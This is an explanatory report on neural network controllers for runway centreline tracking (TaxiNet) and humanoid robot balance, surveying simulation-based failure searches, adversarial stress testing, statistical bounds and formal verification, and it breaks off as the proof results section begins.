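# Neural network controllers for runway centreline tracking and humanoid balance: their use and safety verification

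## How the two controllers work and how they fail

A neural network controller, or learned controller, is a control system in which a trained neural network interprets sensor data, chooses actions, or does both. Roboticists usually call it a policy. It works in a closed loop, in which the controller reads the sensors and issues a command, the machine moves, and the sensors take new readings. Safety is harder to judge than accuracy because an error in one cycle changes the input to the next. A small mistake can die out or grow, and a score on a fixed set of test images does not show which will happen.

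A learned controller can steer a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline using camera images, but this use is still experimental. Learned controllers that keep humanoid robots upright already run on commercial robots.

### Steering along a centreline

Pilots keep a taxiing aircraft in the middle of the pavement by eye, with some help from GPS. An aircraft that taxis itself relies mainly on GPS, but even good GPS has limited accuracy, and weather or interference can cut the signal. Boeing's patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* gives these as reasons for adding a second source of position data. Boeing's second source is a camera on the wing and a neural network, TaxiNet, that works out the aircraft's position from the picture. The company developed the system for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of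 a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020). *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still described centreline tracking of this kind as experimental.

Most of the published work uses the same set-up. A Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, rolls at 5 m/s (18 km/h) down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State, usually in the flight simulator X-Plane. The network estimates two numbers from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error p is the sideways distance in metres from the centreline to the aircraft, positive to the right. The heading error θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the centreline.

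The network is trained on images labelled with the correct answer. On a real aircraft, a high-accuracy GPS unit can supply the labels, and Boeing's patent describes adding artificially shaken, rotated and lens-flared copies of the images so that the network learns to tolerate wing movement. The network's size varies widely between versions. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes an industrial version that takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels and has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built a far smaller one. They crop out the sky and the aircraft's nose, convert the picture to grey, divide it into 128 boxes and keep only the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each. They then shift all the values so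 that their mean is 0.5, which helps with changes in lighting. The painted lines stand out in the resulting 8 × 16 image, which a network with only 32 hidden units can process. Small networks are easier to check with mathematical tools, so much of what researchers know about TaxiNet concerns small versions of it.

The network does not steer. A handwritten rule does, and Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give it as

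φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where φ is the steering angle in degrees. An aircraft 5 m right of the line and pointing 10° further right gets a command of −8.1°, a turn to the left. The aircraft then moves according to two simple equations. In each time step Δt, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L, the distance between front and back wheels, is 5 m.

With perfect estimates, this works well. In the equations for small angles, the deviation shrinks to about a third of its size every four and a half seconds, with almost no overshoot. It can also work with imperfect estimates. Julian and colleagues ran 400 simulations with their small network and a similar two-term rule. The aircraft started up to 5 m from the centreline and up to 20° askew, in four kinds of cloud cover between 9 am and 3 pm. After 20 seconds it was on average 0.29 m from the centreline, and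 1.0 m in the worst run. These simulations used nominal conditions, and Julian and colleagues warn that skid marks, puddles and paint spots could change the results.

What goes wrong when the estimates are off? Suppose the network always places the aircraft 1.5 m further right than it really is. The aircraft stops turning only when the steering command is zero and it is pointing straight down the runway, so

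0 = −0.74(p + 1.5), which gives p = −1.5 m.

The aircraft settles 1.5 m left of the centreline, while the network estimates that it is exactly on the line. Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet is that the aircraft keep within 1.5 m of the centreline, so this constant error alone takes it to the limit. A constant heading error can have nearly the same effect. If the network always overestimates the heading by 2.5°, the aircraft settles where 0 = −0.74p − 0.44 × 2.5, which is 1.49 m off the centreline. Each degree of constant heading bias moves the aircraft about 0.6 m. Position and heading biases add up when they have the same sign, so 0.75 m and 1.25° together also take the aircraft to the limit.

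Taxiing more slowly does not reduce the offset, because neither the speed nor the wheelbase appears in these sums. A better steering rule helps only in part. The industrial version feeds its estimates to a PID controller, a standard type that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. If the controller accumulates the cross-track estimate, it will in time cancel the offset from a biased heading estimate, but not the offset from a biased cross-track estimate, because it has no other information about where the line is. Correcting that second offset requires another sensor or a better network.

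Real estimation errors come and go with the light, the weather and the state of the markings, and the next good image may correct a short one before it does any harm. A constant error is still the case to keep in mind, because conditions that mislead a camera, such as a low sun, tend to last for the whole taxi. The weak point is the network's estimates. When Fremont and colleagues replaced them with the true values, every failure they had found in simulation disappeared.

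### Training a policy to balance

The Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot that many laboratories use, has 29 driven joints, and its feet can push on the ground but not pull. Nobody has a two-term formula for making a humanoid walk, so roboticists train a network by reinforcement learning. The network controls a simulated robot, a formula scores what happens, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected scores become more likely.

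Canh, Viet and colleagues (2026) describe a typical training method in *SafeGuard ASF*. A simulator runs 4,096 copies of the G1 in parallel and computes their physics 200 times a second. Fifty times a second, the policy reads the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the commanded walking speed and its own recent outputs, then sets a target angle for each of the 29 joints. A simple rule at each joint turns the target into a motor torque that grows with the distance from the target and falls with the speed of the joint, much like a spring with a damper. The policy earns points for matching the commanded speed and staying upright, and loses points for high torques, jerky joint movements and slipping feet. Training a walking policy this way takes 30 to 45 minutes on one graphics card.

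Training discourages falls mostly by ending the attempt. *HULK* (Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of G1 robots that carry heavy loads, stops a simulated attempt when the body tilts more than 70° or anything but a foot touches the ground, and the robot earns no further reward. The policy therefore learns to balance because staying upright earns more reward, and the finished network contains no explicit rule for balance.

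A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so trainers vary the physics from one simulated robot to the next, hoping that the controller will then also work on the real one. Canh and colleagues vary ground friction between 0.5 and 1.25, body mass by 15% and motor strength by 10%, and they push the robots with forces of up to 50 newtons. Dang and colleagues go further, with friction down to 0.3, delays of up to 20 milliseconds between command and movement, sustained pushes of up to 150 newtons, and sudden changes of velocity of up to 2 m/s in each horizontal direction. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) also sets the commanded speed to zero a fifth of the time, so that the robot learns to stand still instead of marching on the spot.

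After training, the network is transferred to the real robot. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it runs on the robot's own computer at 50 Hz, with a motion sensor and joint encoders as its only inputs, while the joint-level rule runs at 500 Hz. The researchers do no further training on the hardware. The motors are often the weak point. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) points out that a real robot controls the electric current in a motor, not the torque at the joint, and that high gear ratios make the relation between the two less certain. Randomised training covers this gap only as far as the trainers correctly guessed what form it would take.

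### Why a push forces a step

A simple model called the linear inverted pendulum captures most of the difficulty of keeping a robot balanced. It treats the robot as a single weight that stays at a constant height h above the ground on a massless leg. If the weight is a horizontal distance x from the point where the foot presses on the ground, it accelerates away from that point at (g/h)x, where g is the acceleration of gravity, so its acceleration increases as it moves further away.

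With ω = √(g/h), every such motion is the sum of one part that shrinks as e^(−ωt) and one that grows as e^(ωt). For a weight 0.9 m up, ω is about 3.3 per second, and the growing part doubles every 0.2 seconds, in which time a 50 Hz policy issues about ten commands. The size of the growing part depends on a single quantity,

ξ = x + v/ω

where v is the horizontal speed of the weight. This is the capture point. If the robot presses on the ground exactly at ξ, the growing part vanishes and the weight glides to rest above the foot.

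*Capture Point* (Pratt, Carff and colleagues, 2006) turned this into a rule for when and where to step. If the capture point lies under the feet, the robot can recover by shifting the pressure under its feet. If it lies outside, the robot has to step so that its support covers the point again. If the point is further away than the leg can reach, the robot needs at least two steps, if it can stop at all.

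For example, a robot might stand still with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground and its toes 12 cm ahead of it. A push then adds 0.5 m/s, the top of the range used by the standard training baseline in *Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*. This moves the capture point forward by 0.5/3.3 = 0.15 m, which is 3 cm past the toes, so the robot must step. If the push had added just under 0.4 m/s, the capture point would have stayed within the foot and the robot would not have needed to step.

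The 3 cm gap between the capture point and the pressure point grows at the same exponential rate as the lean. If the robot presses at the very tips of its toes and takes 0.4 seconds to swing the other foot forward, the gap has become 12 cm by touchdown, and the foot has to land about 24 cm ahead of where the weight started. If the push doubles to 1 m/s, the same calculation gives a step of 80 cm, more than three times as long. At touchdown, the foot would be 40 cm ahead of the weight and would need a friction coefficient of about 0.44 to hold without slipping. Some of the simulated floors in Dang and colleagues' training are more slippery than that. A learned balance controller can therefore look flawless up to some push and fail completely a little beyond it, whereas the offset of a taxiing aircraft grows in proportion to the bias.

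The pendulum model omits sharp hip bends and arm swings, which a real robot can use to keep its balance. Pratt and colleagues added a flywheel to the model and showed that these movements widen the single capture point into a region. In the example, a lunge that cuts the forward speed by a little over 0.1 m/s would bring the capture point back inside the robot's toes. A heavy load in the arms, which the model also omits, makes balancing harder because it displaces the centre of mass for as long as the robot carries it.

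Trained policies do learn these responses. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), Poddar, McCrory and colleagues trained a single policy for the larger Unitree H1-2. The robot uses its ankles and hips against small pushes, steps against larger ones, and gets up after a fall using its hands, elbows and knees. They scored the robot partly on the position of its capture point, and gave the same information to the critic, a second network that predicts future reward and exists only during training. Without these two aids, the simulated robots never learned to get up. With them, the policy recovered in 93.4% of cases across random starting poses and falls, so about one attempt in fifteen failed. Using the capture point in training also does not carry a guarantee over to the finished network, as Dang and colleagues say of their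 own version.

### Stopping and falling

An aircraft at taxi speed can usually get to safety by braking. At 5 m/s, with a moderate deceleration of 2 m/s², it stops in 2.5 seconds and a little over 6 m. Even if it is pointing 10° away from the centreline when braking starts, it drifts only about 1 m further sideways. Brakes are also a mature, separately regulated system. For large aircraft, US rules require that a single failure in the brakes no more than double the stopping distance. The safety margin shrinks quickly as speed rises. At 25 knots, the same braking takes 41 m and the same 10° error carries the aircraft 7 m sideways, before any allowance for a wet surface. A stationary aircraft on a runway in use is also a danger to other traffic. Still, in most taxiing, an engineer who distrusts the network can rely on a fallback of detecting the trouble, braking and handing over to a pilot.

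A humanoid has no comparable safe state. If the power is cut, its joints go slack and it collapses. Even with its legs locked straight, a lean of 1 cm grows to 30 cm in about 1.2 seconds, according to the pendulum equation. The Tiangong 3.0, the robot in *ReLoco* (2026), is 1.70 m tall and weighs 64.5 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 500 joules onto any person or object beside it. An emergency stop can therefore create a danger, whereas on most industrial machines it removes one. Anything that takes over from a failing balance controller must itself be able to balance the robot, or at least bring it down gently, and it must start within a few tenths of a second.

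### What a safety claim has to state

To be checkable, a claim that a controller is safe needs to include the operating conditions, the property that must hold, the tolerable failure rate, and the evidence.

The taxiing example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) covers only 25 knots, a wet runway, dusk and no crosswind, so a claim for those conditions does not cover bright sun. For a humanoid, the conditions would have to include the floor's friction, the load and the strength of the pushes.

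The property "always within 1.5 m of the centreline" makes sense only for an aircraft that starts near the line. For runs that start up to 8 m away, Fremont and colleagues instead require the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in ten seconds or less and then stay there. Research benchmarks often set a very loose limit on the failure rate. *SAVER* (2024) starts the aircraft 5 m off the line and requires at least a 90% probability that it is within 1 m after 100 m of taxiing. With random noise in the camera pixels, the network missed even that target.

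Regulated industries work with far smaller numbers, and the rest of this report uses two of them as yardsticks, the first from aviation. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aircraft, limits a catastrophic failure condition to about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or once in a billion hours. No single failure may cause one, however improbable that failure is. FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) sets looser limits for most small aircraft, including 10⁻⁸ for single-turbine aircraft above 6,000 pounds, such as the Cessna 208B, and 10⁻⁶ for the smallest piston aircraft. It derives the 10⁻⁶ limit from accident rates. Small single-engine aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, roughly a tenth of these were traced to aircraft systems, and the FAA divided that tenth among an assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions.

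A "catastrophic" failure is one that causes multiple deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Rolling onto the grass at 5 m/s may be far less serious. If the worst credible result is some injuries and a significant loss of safety margin, the FAA classes the failure as "major" and asks for a probability of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If a few people could be badly hurt or killed, the failure is "hazardous" and the figure is 10⁻⁷. The classification depends on what and who is beside the runway, since the guidance for large aircraft also covers ground crew. The failure probability allowed for the same taxiing network could therefore vary ten-thousandfold with the speed and the surroundings.

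The second yardstick comes from machinery. A safety function is a part of a machine whose failure would immediately raise the risk of injury, and engineers grade its reliability in performance levels from a to e. Level d, commonly required for industrial robots, means between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 110 to 1,100 years of continuous running. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ limits how often a failure condition with a given outcome may occur, whereas the machinery figure limits how often the protection itself fails, whether or not anyone is near enough to be hurt. The higher number therefore doesn't by itself make the machinery standard more lenient. The machinery figure applies to a humanoid's balance only if balance counts as a safety function.

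## Searching simulators for failures

Tests on a real runway are slow, and a failed test of a humanoid can break the robot, so engineers look for failures in simulation first. They can run random cases and count the failures, or use falsification, an automated search for conditions in which the simulated system violates its safety requirement.

A falsification tool needs a description of the scenes it may try, a simulator that runs them, a numerical score for each run, and a search method that uses the scores to pick the next scenes. The score is numerical because a plain pass or fail doesn't show which passing runs came closest to failing. If the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline, the score is 1.5 minus the run's largest cross-track error in metres. A run with a largest error of 1.4 m scores 0.1 and narrowly passes, so the search tries similar scenes, perhaps with a lower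 sun or a sharper starting angle, until the score drops below zero. One common method, cross-entropy sampling, draws a batch of random scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores, and draws the next batch mostly from similar scenes.

### Four thousand runs of TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues were the first to take an industrial system through the whole cycle of searching, diagnosis and retraining. They used the VerifAI toolkit and described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language that lets users specify a range or a probability instead of a fixed value. Boeing supplied TaxiNet without revealing its training images, so the testers at Berkeley could not know where the gaps in its training were. They later learned the training settings, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, with much the same results.

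The Scenic program placed the aircraft up to 8 m from the centreline, turned up to 30° away from it, and anywhere along 2,000 m of runway. It set the time between 6 am and 6 pm, used one of six cloud types, and added rain in a third of the runs. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds in X-Plane. From any of these starts, a well-steered aircraft could get within 1.5 m of the centreline in the ten seconds allowed, so no failure was due to an impossible start.

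Random sampling was enough to find many failures. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. Because VerifAI stores the scene and score of every run, the researchers could plot the score against each variable to look for causes of failure.

TaxiNet did well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also swerved right off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m from the start. Another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings. Starting far from the centreline or at an extreme angle also caused failures, but a tyre mark on the pavement made almost no difference.

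The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, dark clouds made TaxiNet much worse, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky, even though the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They switched off shadows in X-Plane, which would be impossible at a real airport, and reran the clear-sky cases. The afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

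They then retrained the network on new images from the Scenic program, without increasing the number of images.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with emphasis on the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

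Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but even the version trained on the most images of the crossing typically strayed several metres there. That version also did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another attempt at a targeted repair, the team enlarged the random training set by 20% with images of the crossing and trained further. The pass rate fell from 82% to 73%, whereas adding the same number of random images raised it to 85%. Because fixing a known failure can cause new ones elsewhere, an engineer has to repeat the whole test after a repair. Fremont and colleagues consider the remaining 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and describe this TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

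### Disturbances that build up over a run

Fremont and colleagues set up a scene and let it run, whereas Julian and colleagues use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm interferes throughout the run. Their small TaxiNet receives one image per second. The algorithm alters each image slightly and learns by trial and error which series of alterations takes the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. It loses more points for less probable alterations and takes a very large penalty if the aircraft completes 200 m without a failure. The highest-scoring series is therefore the most probable failure under the assumed probabilities.

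Even the shrunken image has 128 pixels, too many to alter by trial and error, so the algorithm chooses only how strong the alteration may be and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then finds the pixel changes within that limit that move the steering output furthest in the chosen direction.

When no pixel could change by more than 2.7% of the full brightness range, the search found no sequence of image changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway. At 2.8%, it found one that did so in 26 images. At 3.5%, constantly pushing the aircraft left was not enough, but the search found a sequence that first swung it right and then turned it sharply left and off the taxiway. At 4%, a constant push to the left took it off in 11 images. Random noise had much less effect. At the 3.5% limit, the researchers drew 5,000 random patterns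 for each image and applied the worst, and the aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline.

The aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. When the researchers started the same series at a different point along the taxiway, so that the aircraft crossed on a dash, it stayed on the pavement.

"Most probable" here depends on a bell curve that Julian and colleagues assumed for the strength of the disturbances and did not measure on real cameras. Under that curve, 11 disturbances of 4% are more likely than 26 of 2.8%. Fremont and colleagues argue for their own approach on the grounds that a pattern calculated pixel by pixel may never occur in nature, whereas any airport can have a low sun or a sharp shadow. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses only unaltered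 X-Plane images. It calculates where the aircraft can end up from each starting state and collects the images that lead TaxiNet off the runway at different times of day, in clear and overcast weather.

Whereas these searches judge the network by where the aircraft ends up, a NASA tool called Prophecy examines its individual neurons. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues ran 13,885 images through a large Boeing network and recorded which neurons in its later layers were on or off. An algorithm extracted rules linking these patterns to good or bad estimates. One rule, which 1,792 of the images fitted, is that if five specific neurons are off, the cross-track estimate is within 1 m of the truth. For correct estimates, the neurons in the rule depended on the strip between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as experts expected. In one sequence of wrong estimates, they depended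 on a blue line on the ground. On new images, the best rules for predicting errors were right more than 70% of the time. The Boeing network was too complex for Marabou to prove any of this. For the small TaxiNet, Marabou proved that the cross-track estimate stays within 10 m for 33 of 111 image sequences, but an estimate in that range can still be wrong.

### Attacks on legged robots

Developers usually demonstrate a robot's balance with a standard series of pushes. In *RecoverFormer* (2026), a simulated Unitree G1 received 0.1-second pushes of 50 to 300 newtons to the torso from eight directions, with 200 runs per condition. It recovered every time at up to 100 newtons and in more than 68% of runs at 250 to 300 newtons. A 100-newton push of that length changes the velocity of a 35 kg robot by about 0.3 m/s, so the perfect scores are for fairly mild pushes.

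Standard tests can miss many failures, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed with a four-legged robot in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*. Four standard push tests of up to 100 newtons caused no falls in 1,000 simulated trials. The researchers then trained a second network, an adversary, to choose pushes within the same limit, and it made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, who each had five minutes and a joystick, only three made the robot fall.

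As in falsification, the search's results depend on the score. When the researchers rewarded the adversary only for lowering the robot's walking score, the robot walked badly but stayed up. The adversary succeeded once they rewarded it for tilting and shaking the body and overloading the joints, and penalised it for every moment the robot stayed up.

They also attacked a much stronger controller, from the team that won a US military contest for robots in caves and tunnels. The adversary could falsify the robot's orientation data by up to 3°, change its speed commands by up to 0.5 m/s and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. No single type of attack made the robot fall, but any two together did. On the real robot, the researchers used only false orientation data and altered commands. The robot lost its balance when the orientation error could reach 3° and stayed up when the limit was 2°, as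 in simulation. The researchers also measured errors of almost 3° without any attack, while the robot walked over a flat indoor floor. After further training in which the adversary was active 5% of the time, the controller withstood newly trained attacks of up to 5° and followed its speed commands about as well as before.

*SafeFall* (2025) uses hardware experiments to identify six causes of humanoid falls and finds that they rarely occur alone. For example, a foot may slip during a control delay, or someone may push the robot while its sensors are drifting.

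Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, applied the adversarial method to the G1. Their adversary disturbs the sensor readings, terrain map, joint commands and motor torques, within the same limits as ordinary randomised training. It is penalised for every step at which it interferes, so it learns to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one run it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb the stairs. A policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances and in none under the adversary. After training against the adversary, the success rates were 97.4% under random disturbances and 95.7% under the adversary.

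The 95.7% was measured under the kind of attack the policy had trained with, so it may overstate the policy's robustness. In a simple experiment, Shi and colleagues trained their robot against pushes towards one side only, and a new adversary quickly made it fall by pushing it the other way. The physical trials are better evidence that the G1 improved. On real slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, with 20 attempts on each, the randomly trained policy succeeded 64 times out of 100 and the adversarially trained one 90 times. The gain was largest on stairs, from 9 successes to 17.

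*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) notes that only a few studies generate failure cases for legged robots. It searches for a varied set of terrains that defeat the controller, because an ordinary search tends to settle on a single weakness. *AGILE* (2026) adds scripted tests, such as a gradual sweep through the walking speeds, because random runs alone can miss failures that appear only under controlled conditions. *OneSteer* (2026) searches for failures without a simulator. Its controller generates movement plans from random noise, and when the plans for a motion clip vary widely from one draw of noise to the next, the robot is likely to fail on that clip. When clips were ranked by this variation, 91% of the top 2% were real failures. The ranking is less reliable further down, so it works better for finding some failures quickly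 than for finding them all.

### What a search without failures proves

A failure found in simulation proves that the simulated system breaks its requirement, and anyone with the same software can rerun the case. A search that finds no failure proves much less, because a better search might have found one. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, anyone who had stopped after the 1,000 standard trials would have called the controller safe.

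If the runs are a random sample from stated conditions, the absence of failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate under those conditions. With a true failure rate p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so n clean runs show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. None of Julian and colleagues' 400 ordinary simulations ended more than about 1 m from the centreline, so the chance of ending more than 1.5 m away is below about 0.75%, at the same confidence level. Small samples leave much more uncertainty. *Terrain Traversal Without Motion Priors* (2026) tests a humanoid with 20 runs per condition and reports error bars. By its method, even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a failure rate of 16%.

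*SAVER* turns this reasoning into a tool that also works when some runs fail. To know a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most β of being wrong, it needs

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

runs. For its TaxiNet test, ε is 0.1 and β is 0.001, which gives 381 runs, or about two hours of X-Plane. The aircraft, which started 10° askew as well as 5 m off the line, missed the target of a 90% probability of ending within 1 m of it.

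*SAVER* then calculates how much wider the limit would have to be. In the 381 runs, 90% of the final positions were within 1.9 m. That percentage may be off by ten points, so only 80% is guaranteed. A second formula uses 126 runs and takes the worst result among them, 2.25 m. With 99.9% confidence, at least 90% of all runs end within that distance.

Sampling can therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate even when no failure is found, but showing that the rate is very low takes many runs. The FAA asks that a "major" failure occur no more than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 simulated hours without a failure. *SAVER*'s simulations ran at roughly the speed of real time, so one computer would need 34 years and a thousand computers about 12 days. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a thousand computers would need more than 340 years. If engineers know which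 cases are dangerous, they can reduce these times by sampling those cases more often and correcting for it afterwards. The next section covers mathematical proof, which does not rely on sampling.

The bound also holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. In Shi and colleagues' 1,000 trials with random pushes, the robot never fell, which puts its failure rate below 0.3% under those conditions. The adversary's pushes were no stronger but made it fall every time. The adversary's success rate overstates the everyday risk, because nothing in ordinary use selects the worst push at the worst moment. But real disturbances are not independent random noise either. A biased sensor stays biased from one step to the next, and stairs disturb a robot just when it is least stable. A low failure rate in random tests is convincing only if the testers can show that their random conditions resemble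 the real ones.

### How far to trust the simulator

Failures and successes in simulation both depend on the simulator's realism. Fremont and colleagues noticed that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when its rain setting was about 25% or higher, so a test in "10% rain" would have been a test in dry weather. The aircraft fails at the runway crossing in X-Plane, but only a camera at the airport can show whether the real markings disappear in the same way. Julian and colleagues suggested checking X-Plane against a real aircraft on a taxiway.

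For robots, the main concern is the simulator's physics. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, a humanoid policy with standard randomised training was commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s in a simulator that included some joint stiffness. It didn't move forward at all. The original training simulator left out this stiffness, so no search in it could have found the failure. A policy trained with the paper's own method, which adds varied errors to the joint torques, walked at 0.36 m/s in the same test.

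Many developers repeat their tests in a second simulator, as *AGILE* does. This exposes a policy that exploits the quirks of one program, but two simulators can leave out the same effect. Comparing a simulator with the real robot is hard because a legged robot is so unstable that tiny differences at the start soon lead to quite different movements. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) therefore compare how often each joint angle, joint speed and command occurs in simulation and in reality, instead of matching movements moment by moment. They adjust the simulated motors until these frequencies agree. With less than five minutes of data from a real four-legged robot, they substantially reduced its drift, even when it walked on two legs.

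Dao and Fern point out that their simulator becomes accurate only around the movements the robot makes. This is fine for improving a walk, but it seriously limits falsification, because the search is designed to drive the robot into stumbles and extreme postures, where nobody has compared the simulator with reality.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on the difference between simulated and real motion that holds over the whole range of states with a stated confidence. To make the limit tight, engineers have to sample those states densely. This is feasible for a taxiing aircraft because two numbers describe its deviation from the centreline. But the joint angles and speeds of a G1 humanoid alone add up to 58 numbers, and sampling ten values of each would give 10⁵⁸ combinations.

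*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) treats a policy trained in simulation as a candidate and updates an upper limit on its safety cost as data arrive from runs on the real system. Engineers deploy the candidate only if that limit falls below the permitted level before the data budget runs out. Under the method's assumptions, the chance of accepting an unsafe candidate stays below a figure chosen in advance, however many times the engineers check. The method doesn't try to certify the simulator, and it still requires data from the real machine.

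## Proving that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway

Simulator searches try some starting positions and some images, whereas a proof has to cover all of them. The positions are easy to define as a rectangle containing every cross-track error up to 10 m and every heading error up to 10°. The images are harder to define because the small TaxiNet receives 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 brightness values, and nobody can write down which combinations of values are pictures of a runway. A proof that had to cover every combination would fail, because most are visual noise that could produce almost any steering command. Checking them one by one is also infeasible, since even if each pixel could only be dark or bright, there would be 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

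Most earlier proofs about image networks took one real picture and showed that small changes to its pixels cannot change the output much. These proofs cover camera noise, but not a skid mark or a different time of day, which can change many pixels substantially.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues trained a surrogate image generator, a neural network that takes the aircraft's cross-track and heading errors and produces the image the camera would take there. They connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network maps the aircraft's true position to TaxiNet's estimate of it, so a proof about the network has to cover a range of positions, which is easy to describe, rather than a range of images.

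Pictures with the same two errors can differ, for example because a painted dash may or may not be in view. The generator therefore has two further inputs, called latent variables, to account for such differences. During training, these variables come to control whatever varies between pictures with the same two errors, without anyone assigning them a meaning in advance.

The training set was 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of the runway, with the aircraft up to 11 m from the centreline and up to 30° out of line with it. The researchers trained the generator against a second network, the discriminator, which learned to distinguish generated images from real ones. This produced good images, but most verification tools can't handle a generator of that type, so the researchers trained a simpler network, with four layers of 256 units, to imitate the first. They also tried training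 the simpler network directly against the discriminator. It produced only images of the gaps between dashes, which were enough to fool the discriminator, and a proof based on it would have left out the dashes.

The next step is to divide the positions into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm wide and half a degree across. For each cell, a program called a neural network verifier finds the lowest and highest steering commands that the joined network can produce for any position in the cell and any values of the latent variables.

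A verifier calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a neuron receives 2a − b, and a and b both lie between 0 and 1, its input lies between −1 and 2. The neurons in these networks replace negative values with zero, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this through all the layers gives limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the cell, although they may be much wider than necessary. Katz and colleagues used a modified version of a verifier called DeepZ, which also tracks how the values depend on one another. Where the limits were still too wide, their program split the cell into smaller pieces and repeated the calculation on each.

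The equations of motion are then used to convert each range of steering commands into a list of cells the aircraft could enter next. Following these lists from a set of starting cells gives the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in after a given time.

### One step by hand

As in the earlier example, an aircraft 5 m right of the centreline and pointing 10° further right gets a steering command of −8.1° if TaxiNet's estimates are exact. With a speed of 5 m/s, a wheelbase of 5 m and a time step of 0.1 seconds, the new position and heading are

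p = 5 + 5 × 0.1 × sin 10° = 5.09 m

θ = 10° − 0.1 × tan 8.1° (in radians, or 0.8°) = 9.2°.

The aircraft is still moving away from the line, but it has begun to turn back.

Suppose the estimates may be wrong by up to 0.5 m and 2° in either direction. The command can then be anything from −9.35° to −6.85°. After one step, the position is still 5.09 m, because steering changes the heading first, but the heading lies between 9.06° and 9.31°. After the second step, the possible positions span about 2 mm and the heading lies between 8.14° and 8.66°. The uncertainty in the heading has doubled, from 0.26° to 0.52°. After ten steps, or one second, it is about 3.1°.

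The calculation overstates this growth. To find the highest possible heading after the second step, it starts from 9.31° and applies the weakest possible correction, the one for an estimated heading of 7.06°. But an aircraft at 9.31° would give an estimate of at least 7.31°. Only an aircraft at 9.06° could give an estimate of 7.06°, so the calculation combines the heading of one aircraft with the correction for another. If the estimation errors vary freely within their limits, the true spread after one second is about 2°, not 3.1°. The calculated range eventually doubles about every 1.3 seconds, while the real aircraft settles within about 1.7 m of the centreline.

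Dividing the positions into small cells limits this effect, because two aircraft in the same cell differ in heading by less than half a degree.

### What the proof established

Katz and colleagues set out to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and that the controller brings it towards the middle.

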